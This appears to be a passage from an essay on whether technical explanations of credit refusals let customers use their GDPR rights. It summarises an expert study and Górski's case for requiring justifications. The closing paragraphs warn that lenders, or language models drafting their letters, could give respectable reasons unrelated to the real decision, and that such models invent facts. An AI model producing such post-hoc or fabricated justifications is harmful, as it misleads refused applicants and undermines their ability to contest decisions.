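In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts whether common technical explanations would let bank customers use their rights under the GDPR. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. The experts acted as the bank's legal consultant and considered two imaginary customers whom a credit model had refused. The model had correctly judged one to be a high risk but had misjudged the other.

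The explanations were of four kinds:

- a chart of how much each fact matters across all customers
- a chart of how each fact affected this customer's result
- a table of altered applications that would have succeeded
- a pair of rules, one that led to the refusal and one that would have led to approval

Everyone saw the first kind and two of the other three.

The experts thought the chart about all customers was the least useful, because it gave customers no information about their own cases. They were evenly split on whether the chart about one customer would help that customer contest the refusal. A small majority thought the table of altered applications would help, but most considered it inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One expert said the table "seems great to make a customer happy", since it supports recourse by showing how to improve the next application,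 but did not see how it would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination and contest a decision on that ground.

Another expert liked the table because customers could check that the bank had entered their data correctly. The researchers showed the customer's data next to every explanation of an individual case, so this advantage may have come from the data rather than the altered applications.

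The rankings are only suggestive because there were so few experts, and just four of them judged the rules. The experts also gave much the same answers for the correct refusal and the mistaken one, so they seem to have judged the format rather than the decision. The study therefore cannot show whether any of the explanations would help a lawyer notice that a customer had been wrongly refused.

But the experts, who specialise in the law on automated decisions, also found the explanations hard to understand. One said of the charts that "it was very unclear what actually was going on". If specialists struggle with a chart, an ordinary lawyer representing a refused applicant is unlikely to understand a set of weights without paying a statistician for help.

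### Asking for reasons instead of technical detail

Górski concludes from such difficulties that the law should require justification. Górski argues that engineers developed technical explanations for their own use, but consumers need information they can act on. Raw results from explanation software don't provide it, nor does a bare statement that the lender used AI. According to Górski, source code, weights and training data wouldn't provide it either, even if companies disclosed them all.

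Overall weights can also mislead. Income might have half the weight across all customers, yet one person might be refused because of their credit history. Górski reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam nevertheless required a company to disclose only the overall weights.

Górski compares lenders with judges. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not a description of which neurons fired during the trial. A judge who relies on an expert must do more than report that the expert has decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a scoring system should meet the same standard.

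For our applicant, such a justification might read: "Your file shows an unpaid phone bill. In our experience, people with one unpaid bill fail to repay more often, so we lend to them only if they earn at least 36,000. The law lets us consider your financial circumstances if our information is relevant and accurate." The applicant could dispute the bill, ask for the evidence about repayment, or argue that a bill this old is no longer relevant. An attribution of -0.6 for the collection gives the applicant no basis for any of these challenges.

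The main danger is that a lender could write a respectable justification that has little to do with why its system refused the loan. If the letter cites the phone bill but the model would have refused the applicant without it, removing the bill from the file will change nothing. CK's case shows this is a realistic worry, since the company's information suggested that her credit was very good. The Court requires the company to explain what it "actually applied", which guards against such letters better than only requiring it to give good reasons.

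The comparison with judges also leaves out appeals. A judge's written reasons may differ from the thoughts that led to the ruling, but a higher court can overturn the ruling if those reasons are bad. Bad reasons from a lender should have similar consequences. If the applicant shows that the phone bill belongs to somebody else, the lender should have to decide again without it, and should not be allowed to substitute a reason it had never mentioned.

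Górski accepts that lenders can use technical methods to find out how a system works, as long as a person turns the results into something the consumer can use. But Górski also suggests that language models could write the justifications, while acknowledging that they sometimes invent facts and would need logical rules to constrain them. Such a model could produce a convincing legal argument for refusing almost anyone, including an applicant whose only debt on file belongs to a stranger.
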